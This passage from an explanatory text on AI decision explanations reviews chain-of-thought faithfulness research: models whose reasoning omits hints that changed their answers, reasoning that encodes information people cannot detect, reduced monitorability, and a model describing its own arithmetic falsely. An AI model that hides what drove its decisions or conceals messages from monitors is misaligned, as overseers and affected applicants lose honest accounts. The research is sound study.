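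The guarantee is also weaker than the one for the loan tree, because it holds only while the free inputs stay within a set distance of their original values. A pixel outside the explanation might be allowed to darken slightly but not to turn black. For a loan, this would be like proving that high debt guarantees a refusal as long as the applicant's income doesn't change by more than €50. If the distance is small, many pixels that matter will seem unnecessary.

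*FAME* (2026) reduces the computation needed by using abstract interpretation, which calculates a range that the output must fall within instead of its exact value. Suppose part of a network adds x to 1 and then subtracts x again, where x is between 0 and 1. The result is always 1, but a calculation that treats the two uses of x as unrelated gives a range of 0 to 2. If the decision requires a result above 0.5, this range is too wide to prove that x is irrelevant, so x stays in the explanation. An explanation computed this way is still guaranteed to be sufficient, but it may contain more inputs than it needs.

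*FAME* also estimates how many extra inputs there could be. The method includes a search for a changed input that flips the decision, which proves that a particular input has to stay. Its explanations were consistently smaller than those of an earlier method, VERIX+, and took less time to compute. It also produced what the paper describes as the first formal explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a type of deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photos in ten categories. Exact methods become impractical at that size.

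These networks are tiny compared with the language models that people consult for advice. Even a perfect result for CIFAR-10 would only be a set of pixels that guarantees the answer "ship". A person could see a funnel and a hull in those pixels, but the idea that ships have funnels would come from the person, because the explanation does not identify anything that the network recognised.

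## Using a language model's written reasoning as the explanation

A language model can write out reasoning for a decision in words, which an image classifier cannot. If a loan officer asks one whether to lend to an applicant, it may write several paragraphs about her income, her debts and the lender's rules before it gives a decision. The text looks like a chain of reasoning that nobody had to program, record or derive. Whether it explains the decision depends on how much it influenced the decision.

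### Where the text comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running a calculation on all the text so far, including the user's question and whatever the model has already written. When the model reaches the answer, its chain of thought is part of this input, so the answer can draw on it. But the input also includes the question, and the model may be able to answer from that without using the chain of thought.

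Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income, and has a language model apply the rule. The model writes:

1. Her income is €2,400 a month.
2. Her debt payments are €1,080, which is 45 per cent of her income.
3. The limit is 40 per cent.
4. The lender should refuse the loan.

The written steps would be the same whether or not they affected the model's decision to refuse the applicant. The model may have needed to write down 45 per cent before it could compare the figure with the limit, or it may have been already bound to refuse before it wrote a word, perhaps because of the applicant's address. MYCIN printed each rule from the same stored copy that it ran, but nothing ties a language model's text to its computation in that way.

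Users prompted early chains of thought by asking the model to work step by step or by showing it a few worked examples to follow. Developers have since trained models to write long chains by reinforcement learning, the method of rewards and penalties that taught the hospital robot its route. The model writes many chains, a program checks the final answers, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds of chain that led to correct answers. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

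A prompted chain imitates the explanations people write, so it is likely to be plausible. Reinforcement learning favours text that helps the model reach correct answers, but that text may not tell a reader why the model reached them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) points out that a reward for the final answer alone puts no direct pressure on the model to keep its chain readable or faithful. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with such rewards without first being trained on worked examples, wrote chains that mixed languages and were hard to read.

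### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show

All three companies offer summaries of the chain, according to their developer guides in late 2026. OpenAI withholds the raw text and returns a summary only if the developer requests one. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain. A different model writes the summary, and recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text unless the developer changes the default. Several of these models may refuse if a user asks for the internal reasoning as part of the answer.

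Google returns "thought summaries" when a developer turns them on. Google's Japanese-language guide, *Gemini の思考*, warns that some blocks of reasoning come with an empty summary or no summary at all.

Raw chains are available from open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to pass on the raw chains, and notes that the models OpenAI hosts itself do not provide them through the interface the document discusses.

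A summary can also leave out information that was in the chain. If the loan officer reads a summary that doesn't mention the applicant's address, she can't tell whether the chain left it out or the summary did. The 2026 studies discussed below tested the raw chains of open-weight models, so their results don't apply directly to the summaries that these companies' customers read.

### Four tests

Nobody can read a language model's computation as easily as its text, so most researchers change something and observe what happens. The loan decision can illustrate four such tests:

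1. Insert a hint. Add a note to the file that the branch manager expects an approval. If the model now approves the loan, check whether its chain mentions the note.
2. Cut the chain short. Keep only the first step and make the model answer immediately. If it still refuses, it did not need to write the rest.
3. Insert an error. Change 45 per cent to 25 per cent, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If it now approves the loan, the answer depended on that figure.
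4. Remove a single step. Delete the step about debt, or have the model write another in its place, and see whether the decision changes.

The hint test checks whether the text reports something that influenced the answer. The other tests check whether the text itself influenced the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the work of three teams that produced the main early results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues put biasing cues into questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' chains of reasoning gave other reasons. In the same year Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, reworded them and added mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain mentioned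 it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

### Counting mentions of a hint

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 four-option questions, then asks each again with a hint towards an option the model did not choose the first time. On the second run, 100 answers change to the hinted option and a total of 20 change to one of the other two.

Models sometimes change their answers when the wording of a prompt changes, whatever the new words are. Since 20 answers moved to the two unhinted options, 10 to each, about 10 of the 100 moves to the hinted option were probably chance as well. That leaves about 90 that the hint caused. If 30 chains of reasoning mention the hint, the rate is 30 out of 90, or 33 per cent.

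Without the correction, the rate would be 30 per cent. The difference is small because this hint was strong. If a weaker hint had moved only 20 answers, half of those moves would have been due to chance, and five mentions of the hint would be a rate of 50 per cent with the correction and 25 per cent without it. The calculation assumes that chance moves are spread evenly over the options and that the chains of reasoning behind them don't mention the hint.

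Young ran a large version of this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints towards wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in about a third of the runs with a written hint, which gave 10,276 cases to examine. This rate is not corrected for chance.

Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified 69.7 per cent of the chains as faithful. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

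Young also used a second method on the same chains. A program searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and accepted any chain that contained one. Three other language models voted on the rest. The second method gave 82.6 per cent overall, but the two methods disagreed much more about particular hints:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then a vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
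| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate by the phrase search and the second lowest by the judge, Claude Sonnet 4. This is probably because the phrase search only checked whether a chain mentioned the hint, while the judge had to decide whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. Suppose a chain mentions the professor and then presents a scientific argument for the same option, as if the argument had settled the question. The phrase search accepts this chain, but the judge may reject it for misrepresenting the hint's role.

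Both methods have weaknesses. The voting models saw only 4,000 characters of each chain, but half of one tested model's chains were longer than 3,818 tokens, so the voters could have missed a hint mentioned late in a chain. Young did not have people label a sample of the chains to check which method was more accurate.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent for faithfulness, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that the judge was more lenient and that the model may have changed. The two figures therefore do not show that chains are becoming more faithful.

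A model's tendency to mention a hint may depend as much on whether the hint is helpful or harmful as on its wording. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Reasons that do not reach the answer

Most people read only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

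| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

By this count, someone who saw only the answers would have learned of the hint in a third of the cases, and someone who also saw the reasoning in 88 per cent. The gap varied widely between models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the reasoning contained the words in 93 per cent of cases, but none of its 819 final answers did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in only 19.6 per cent of cases.

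The word search is crude. Young's lists include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in ordinary reasoning about a science question. The reasoning is also usually much longer than the answer, so it has more chances to contain them. But the search misses mentions that use other words, such as "the person asking seems knowledgeable".

A short answer also leaves out most of the reasoning, including parts that nobody would want to hide, so omitting the hint doesn't imply concealment. Young hypothesizes that rewarding only correct answers taught the models to omit mentions of the hint from their replies, but the study did not test this. Whatever the reason, a loan officer often can't tell from the answer alone that the branch manager's note persuaded the model.

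### When an error in the chain changes the answer

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step to make it wrong, deleted everything after it and forced the model to continue. In the loan example, if 45 per cent were changed to 25 per cent, the model might refuse the loan anyway without comment, write "Wait, that should be 45" and refuse, or approve the loan.

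They ran this on Google's Gemma-2-9B and two other small models. The table shows how often the models followed the error to a wrong answer, and how often Gemma had answered the questions correctly in the first place:

| Questions | Gemma's accuracy | Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Academic multiple choice | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
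| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma almost always ignored errors in problems that were easy for it, but followed them much more often in hard ones. Llama showed the same pattern. The DeepSeek model, which had reasoning training, followed fewer errors overall, possibly because that training encourages checking.

The comparison between rows is not quite fair, because the errors in the maths problems were wrong numbers and those in the other questions were false statements. So Jia and Mu also tried each kind of error on the other kind of task. False statements in the school maths problems misled Gemma 6.5 per cent of the time, while wrong numbers in a hard arithmetic task misled it 64.5 per cent of the time. The arithmetic task is an extreme case, since wrong numbers misled the model less than 20 per cent of the time in two other hard tasks, on logic and counting.

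The academic questions give cleaner evidence because they all have the same format and received the same kinds of error. Gemma followed the error in 7.5 per cent of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent in a subject called global facts.

Some of the figures for hard tasks are too high because the scoring program marked correct answers as wrong. Two people labelled a random sample by hand and found that Gemma had followed the error in none of the maths cases, 15 per cent of the multiple-choice cases and 24 per cent of the hard reasoning cases, compared with the program's figure of 44 per cent for the hard reasoning cases. The trend remains, but it is weaker than in the table.

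Cases in which the model ignored the error are harder to interpret. An accountant who notices a mistake in her notes and carries on with the right figure has not shown that her notes are useless. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recoveries from explicit corrections, but the split depended almost entirely on the instructions they gave the language model that sorted them. Across four versions of these instructions, the share of silent recoveries ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent.

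Jia and Mu also stress that they tested only whether changing the text changes the answer. A model might work out the loan decision internally and then describe that work correctly. Its chain would then be faithful, even though changing it would not change the decision.

### The steps that mattered

A reader of a long chain usually wants to know which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting models in the middle of their own reasoning. They took the text up to a given step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how many of the continuations reached the original answer. Then they did the same with the next step included. If V is the share before the step and Q the share after it, the step's importance is:

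A = Q − V

In one geometry problem, the chain contains two remarks that look equally useful. The first is "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and it made no difference. The second is "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". It led the model to a wrong sign, and raised the share of continuations that reached the original answer from about 52 to 94 per cent:

A = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

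Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were 95 per cent sure that it changed the share by more than 0.1. Fewer than one step in 50 qualified in their main test, which used chains that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, produced while working on maths problems.

Du and colleagues then had other language models judge from the text alone which steps were consequential. Even a perfect judge would appear to make some mistakes, because 50 continuations give only an estimate of a step's importance. The researchers estimated the highest score a judge could expect by using half of the continuations to predict the results of the other half. The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of that limit.

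Training helped the judges mostly with chains that ended in wrong answers. Of the 0.5 per cent of steps the trained judges rated most important, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in those chains, close to the limit of about 61 per cent. In chains that ended in correct answers, only 8 to 16 per cent were consequential, compared with a limit of 72 per cent. The result for wrong answers may overstate the judges' ability, since the model often produced a wrong answer suddenly in its last step, which is easy to spot.

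The largest trained judge did little better than the smallest, which suggests that the text contains few clues, although a better judge might still find some that these missed. If there are few clues, a loan officer who reads a chain and decides which sentence determined the outcome is probably guessing.

### Why one chain can pass and fail

The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. In the loan example, restarting the model before step 2 would probably make it calculate 45 per cent again every time. Every continuation would then end in refusal, just as it did with the original step, so the step's measured importance would be zero. But changing the figure to 25 per cent might well reverse the decision. The first result would mean that the model was going to reach this step anyway, and the second that it relied on the step once it was there. Du and colleagues acknowledge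 this and give a similar example from logic.

A chain can also mention a hint without any of its steps affecting the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong, and added a hint that the writer was not. The hint raised the share of answers that agreed with it from 37 to 95 per cent, and cut the share of chains with at least one step that affected the answer from 58 to 15 per cent. The hint had usually settled the answer before the model wrote its first step, so even a sentence that openly mentioned the hint did not change it.

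Du and colleagues go too far when they describe problems where a high share of continuations from the first step reach the correct answer as effectively solved before the response begins, because each continuation contains new reasoning. If 50 out of 50 continuations are correct, the model reliably solves the problem, but it may still need to write something before answering. The test that cuts the chain short would show whether this is necessary.

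Which test to use on a given chain depends on what someone wants to know. An auditor looking for a hidden influence needs the hint test, while an engineer checking whether a false sentence in a retrieved document could make the answer wrong needs to insert errors.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning does not by itself explain its answer. They require an explanation to get the causally important parts right. A chain of thought fails this requirement if it omits the hint that led to the answer, even if its other steps are sensible. It also fails if it mentions the hint but credits the answer to a scientific argument that played no part.

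Other researchers find a model's written reasoning informative when the task requires it. Du and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues and METR, who both observed in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to do well. Similarly, a person can solve an easy problem in her head and write down anything, but she needs her notes for a hard one. The results for Gemma and Llama fit this view, since their answers depended more on the written reasoning when the questions were harder.

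Someone monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour needs its written reasoning to reveal a harmful plan, but does not need a correct account of every cause. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that chains of reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring even when they are not faithful. METR used the writing of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in a similar way.

The argument from necessity is much weaker for simple influences. A model can defer to a professor, or penalise an applicant for her address, without writing anything down. Someone contesting a refusal most needs to discover influences like these, which can affect answers to hard questions as well as easy ones. A chain may therefore be poor evidence of why a model favoured one applicant over another, even if it is good evidence of how the model carried out a long calculation.

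Even when a model relies on its written reasoning to reach an answer, the words may carry different information for the model than for a reader. Young cites an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt in which models' ordinary-looking reasoning encoded information that people could not detect. Du and colleagues mention a proposal by Levy and colleagues to treat the text as stored working memory rather than a message to anyone, which would mean that the text can be essential to the answer without explaining it.

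Chains of reasoning may also be more useful for monitoring some models than others. OpenAI found reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's reasoning gave an observer less help in detecting misbehaviour.

Training might make a model's written reasoning more faithful. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose rewarding models when their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour across many inputs. For example, if a model writes that it refused a loan because of debt, it should approve the same application with the debt removed. They also cite an experiment in which training for consistency made models more likely to agree with the user, so the method needs care.

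A loan officer can run the same kind of check without any training by changing a copy of the file and rerunning the model, as Debrief did with its simulated pilot. For example, she could remove the branch manager's note to see whether the approval depended on it. But she would first have to suspect that the note mattered, and a chain of reasoning that leaves it out gives her no reason to suspect this.

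## Tying the stated chain to the actual computation

A loan officer who doesn't suspect the branch manager's note would be safer with a chain of reasoning that cannot leave out whatever decided the case. Researchers have tried to provide one either by having a program with readable steps make the decision instead of the language model, or by tracing the computation inside the network.

### Letting a program draw the conclusion

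In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model writes its reasoning in an explicit form and an ordinary program executes it to get the answer. For the refused loan, the model might write:

```
income = 2400
payments = 1080
share = payments / income
refuse = share > 0.40
```

The program works out a share of 0.45 and refuses the loan. If someone changes 1080 to 600, the share becomes 0.25 and the program approves the loan. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model might refuse the loan even after that change. The branch manager's note can still affect the decision, but only by changing one of these four lines. If the note led the model to write 0.50 as the limit, the loan officer could see the wrong number.

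*Logic-LM* (2023) does the same with logic. A language model translates a problem into symbols, a solver derives the answer, and a further step turns the answer back into English. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) includes examples of such translations. In one, which uses a made-up word, "Every dumpus is not red" becomes a rule that if x is a dumpus, x is not red. Given that Stella is a dumpus, the solver can derive that Stella is not red. *Logic-LM* guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct.

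### One patient, one trial

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Language models turn the trial's requirements and the patient's record into formal statements, and apply the clinic's policies for missing information. A solver then checks whether all the statements can be true together. VERDICT produces four outputs:

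- the decision, which is "eligible" or "ineligible"
- the trace, which records the logical derivation of the decision
- the assumptions, which are values the decision relies on although neither the record nor a policy supplies them
- the pivotal conditions, which are a smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision

Suppose a 61-year-old woman with diabetes wants to join a trial with five requirements:

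| Requirement | Value for this patient | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 75 | 61 | record |
| Type 2 diabetes | yes | record |
| Kidney function of at least 45 | 38 | record |
| No heart attack in the past six months | none | policy: if the record mentions none, assume none |
| Able to attend every week | unknown | no record and no policy |

The solver would handle her case as follows:

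1. It combines the requirements with the four known values. Since 38 is not at least 45, the statements contradict each other, so she is ineligible. This contradiction is the trace.
2. It keeps the requirements fixed and gives up as few of her known values as possible. Giving up her age, her diabetes or the absence of a heart attack leaves the contradiction in place. Giving up the kidney result removes it, so kidney function is the pivotal condition.
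3. It fills in the unknown value so as to favour eligibility. The assumption is that she can attend every week.

A language model then puts the result into words. Its output gives the threshold, that her kidney function would have to be at least 45, rather than the particular value the solver tried.

Now suppose a new test gives 52, which makes her eligible. The solver looks for the smallest change that would exclude her, and changing any one of the five facts would be enough. It weights them equally, so it could return any of them, such as her age. A doctor would probably rather hear that a heart attack would exclude her, because nobody has checked whether she had one.

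### How VERDICT did

The VERDICT team tested its system on 363 patient-trial pairs from TREC 2021, a public benchmark, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing eligible patients and including ineligible ones. VERDICT scored 0.828 with GPT-5-mini as its language model. The best system without a solver scored 0.776, and a rival system with a solver scored 0.700, so adding a solver does not by itself make decisions more accurate.

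The team traced all 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with the benchmark:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| It filled in missing information differently from the benchmark | 31 |
| The benchmark used a broader idea of a match than strict eligibility | 14 |
| A language model mistranslated something | 10 |
| A requirement could not be settled from a patient's record | 3 |
| Part of the trial's description was missing | 1 |

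Nobody could make such a table for a system that goes straight from the documents to a decision. The table leaves out mistranslations that did not change the decision. Some of these exist, since a separate check found that 94.3 per cent of the translated criteria were fully correct.

The most telling test concerned systems that use only a language model. When one of them rejected a patient, the team edited the record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the system again. The best system changed its decision in 65.0 per cent of cases and the worst in 26.6 per cent. A clinician who checked a sample of the edits judged only about 80 per cent of them valid. But even if every changed decision came from a valid edit, the best system would have changed its decision for only about 81 per cent of the valid edits (65/80). In roughly a fifth of those cases, something other than its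 stated reasons would have kept the patient out.

For VERDICT, the corresponding rate is mathematically proven to be 100 per cent, but only for the formal version of the case. If someone edits the written record, a language model has to reread it and may misread it.

VERDICT also applies its policies the same way every time once it has the right values. The systems without a solver reached the decision the policies required in at most 81 per cent of cases, even when the team worked out the missing values for them one condition at a time.

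In a blind comparison, a clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations to one rival system's in 13 of 16 cases, with three ties, and to another's in 11 of 16, with two ties. The comparison used only one clinician and invented patient records, and it did not test whether the explanations were faithful.

### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Suppose a trial's rules state that "patients must not be taking aspirin and warfarin". The doctors who wrote this meant that patients must take neither drug. A language model translates it as a ban on taking both at once. For a patient who takes only aspirin, the solver derives:

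1. She takes aspirin.
2. She does not take warfarin.
3. Therefore she does not take both.
4. Therefore she meets the requirement.

Every step is valid, but she should not be in the trial. Changing the pivotal condition does not reveal the mistake either. The solver reports that she would become ineligible if she started taking warfarin, and if someone changes that fact and runs the solver again, the result changes to ineligible.

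A person can catch the error by comparing the formal requirement with the original sentence. VERDICT stores a link from each condition to its source text, but people may not follow it. The VERDICT team warns that a solver's trace may look authoritative even when the error lies in an earlier step.

One remedy is to have the language model translate the problem several times and take the solver's most common answer, as does LINC, a system described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). This helps with random slips but not with a sentence that the model misreads every time. Another remedy, in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), is to relax the logic when a translation contains errors or the question has no unique answer. The system is then less likely to get stuck, but an answer that depends on a relaxed statement no longer has a proof from the original statements.

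Some decisions cannot be translated at all. A clinical trial may require the doctor to judge that a patient is likely to keep taking the medicine. Someone can write this as "likely to comply = yes", but whoever fills in the "yes" has made the decision, and the proof adds only a trivial step. The same is true of judging whether a defendant's remorse is sincere or choosing which of two good candidates to hire.

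Rules with unlisted exceptions are also difficult. The lender could exempt the nurse who changed hospitals from its rule about time in a job, but only after somebody had thought of such a case.

### Tracing the network itself

When no set of rules captures a language model's decision, researchers can try to follow the computation that produced it. Anthropic published a method for this in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from a particular prompt to the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

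The individual neurons of a network are hard to interpret because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The method gets around this in five steps:

1. Find features. Researchers train a new set of units, called features, to reproduce the neurons' output with only a few active at a time. They used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, of which about 235 were active at each token. To label a feature, they read the texts that activate it most strongly. One might respond to Texas, for example, and another might make the model more likely to name a capital.
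2. Build a replacement model. The features take the place of the neurons. In a smaller test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time. For the prompt they are studying, the researchers then add a correction wherever the two models differ, so that the outputs match exactly. Nobody can interpret these corrections.
3. Measure the links. The strength of a link is the activity of the earlier feature, a, multiplied by the weight of its connection to the later one, w. If a feature for Texas has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6, it contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A later feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links.
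4. Simplify the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program removes those that hardly affect the answer, and people group the remaining features by meaning.
5. Intervene. The researchers return to the original model, suppress or add features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The replacement model, like any surrogate, could reach the same output as the original through a different computation. This is less likely because it imitates every layer of the network instead of only the final answer, but it is still possible. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more with each layer after that. The real evidence therefore comes from the interventions in step 5.

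### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together lead to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

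The researchers tested the middle step directly by swapping one state for another. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features would not have changed the answer.

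The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses the shortcut as well as the two-step route. The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is therefore faithful to only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they studied.

Another of their examples is closer to a real decision. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below her ribs, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt. Suppressing these features changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, a symptom of a gallbladder problem the model had also represented.

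### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done so, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how children learn to add at school. The graph shows a different method, in which two calculations run side by side:

- A rough calculation treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and puts the sum near 92.
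- An exact calculation uses only the last digits. The model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found no step in which the model carried a 1.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is still roughly the right size and ends in 8, as 9 plus 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12. The model answered 91, and the researchers present this result as a warning against reading too much into such numbers.

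The model's explanation is correct arithmetic and would help a child, but it does not describe how the model got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method. The shoppers who attributed their choice of stockings to quality may also have explained their choice through a process separate from the one that produced it.

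### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One large gap is that the method takes the pattern of attention as given. Attention is the part of the network that moves information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph of a loan decision could have the same gap if the model had to choose between "A. Approve" and "B. Refuse".

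The graphs also show only active features, so like Debrief they can miss a decision's dependence on something absent. The corrections from step 2 also sometimes dominate a graph. When a user used scrambled spelling to disguise a request for harmful software, the relevant part of the graph consisted almost entirely of uninterpretable corrections, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

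### Words the model has not written

A newer method from Anthropic looks for words instead of features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find which concepts a model is ready to put into words at each point in its processing. They measured how a small change in the activations (the numbers inside the network while it runs) affects what the model goes on to write. If h stands for the activations at one layer and f for those at the last layer, they calculated:

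J = average of ∂f/∂h

The average covers a thousand prompts, so it reflects the model's general tendency to produce a word rather than the word's use in one sentence. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

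Another experiment shows that a model's report can differ from the process it describes. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal word "Spanish" for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages.

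Reading these words therefore reveals some of the model's unstated steps but can miss processes that don't use them. If a model penalised an applicant for their address as automatically as it continued the Spanish text, the list might contain nothing about addresses. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could find "debt" more easily than "debt payments relative to income".

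### Asking a second model

Several teams have trained language models to describe activations in sentences, since a list of words is not an explanation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take another model's activations and a question about them as input, and answer in ordinary language. A loan officer could in principle ask one whether the lending model was considering the applicant's address.

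Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used two models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions were informative but included false claims about the text the original model was processing, and further training did not make the false claims less frequent.

An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots, in which an oracle fails to report a particular concept although the activations contain it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence an oracle writes is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. If the loan officer relied on an oracle, she would be trusting a second model's text instead of the first's,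 so she would still need an intervention, such as suppressing the representation of the address, to confirm the oracle's answer.

### Training a model to report on itself

A model might be better able than an outsider to describe its own computation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) calls this privileged access and tests it by comparing models' explanations of themselves with explanations learned from other models.

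Training of this kind needs examples of faithful explanations, and nobody has a supply of them. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses "pseudo-faithful" ones. For each text that a model classified, the researchers estimated which word had influenced the result most, then trained the model to name that word. This training can make the model's explanations only as faithful as the estimates.

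*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) avoids the problem by training models on decisions that implied certain preferences, without training the reports. With sustained training, the models could come to describe those preferences accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the decision and to the report. The two patterns of contribution were more alike in models whose reports were faithful. An auditor could use this comparison without knowing whether any particular report was true, but so far it has worked only in a restricted setting.

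Training a model to report its reasoning can also change the decisions it reports on. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations that nobody interrupted, and removing the representations of related words from its activations largely reversed the improvement. Such a change may be welcome, but an auditor who wants to know why a model refused a loan last month needs to question it before retraining it.

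### What each check guarantees and costs

A solver guarantees in advance that the decision follows from the formal statements, but someone has to state the policies, and someone should check the translations against the original documents. An attribution graph comes with no such guarantee. Its links are hypotheses, and each successful intervention is evidence for the links it tests.

A lender that must explain every refusal therefore cannot depend on a method that gives a satisfying account of only a quarter of prompts. It can use a solver if it has rules for the solver to apply. The solver's derivation is also closer to the explanation the Court of Justice requires, although the lender would still have to explain how a language model extracted the figures from the applicant's documents.

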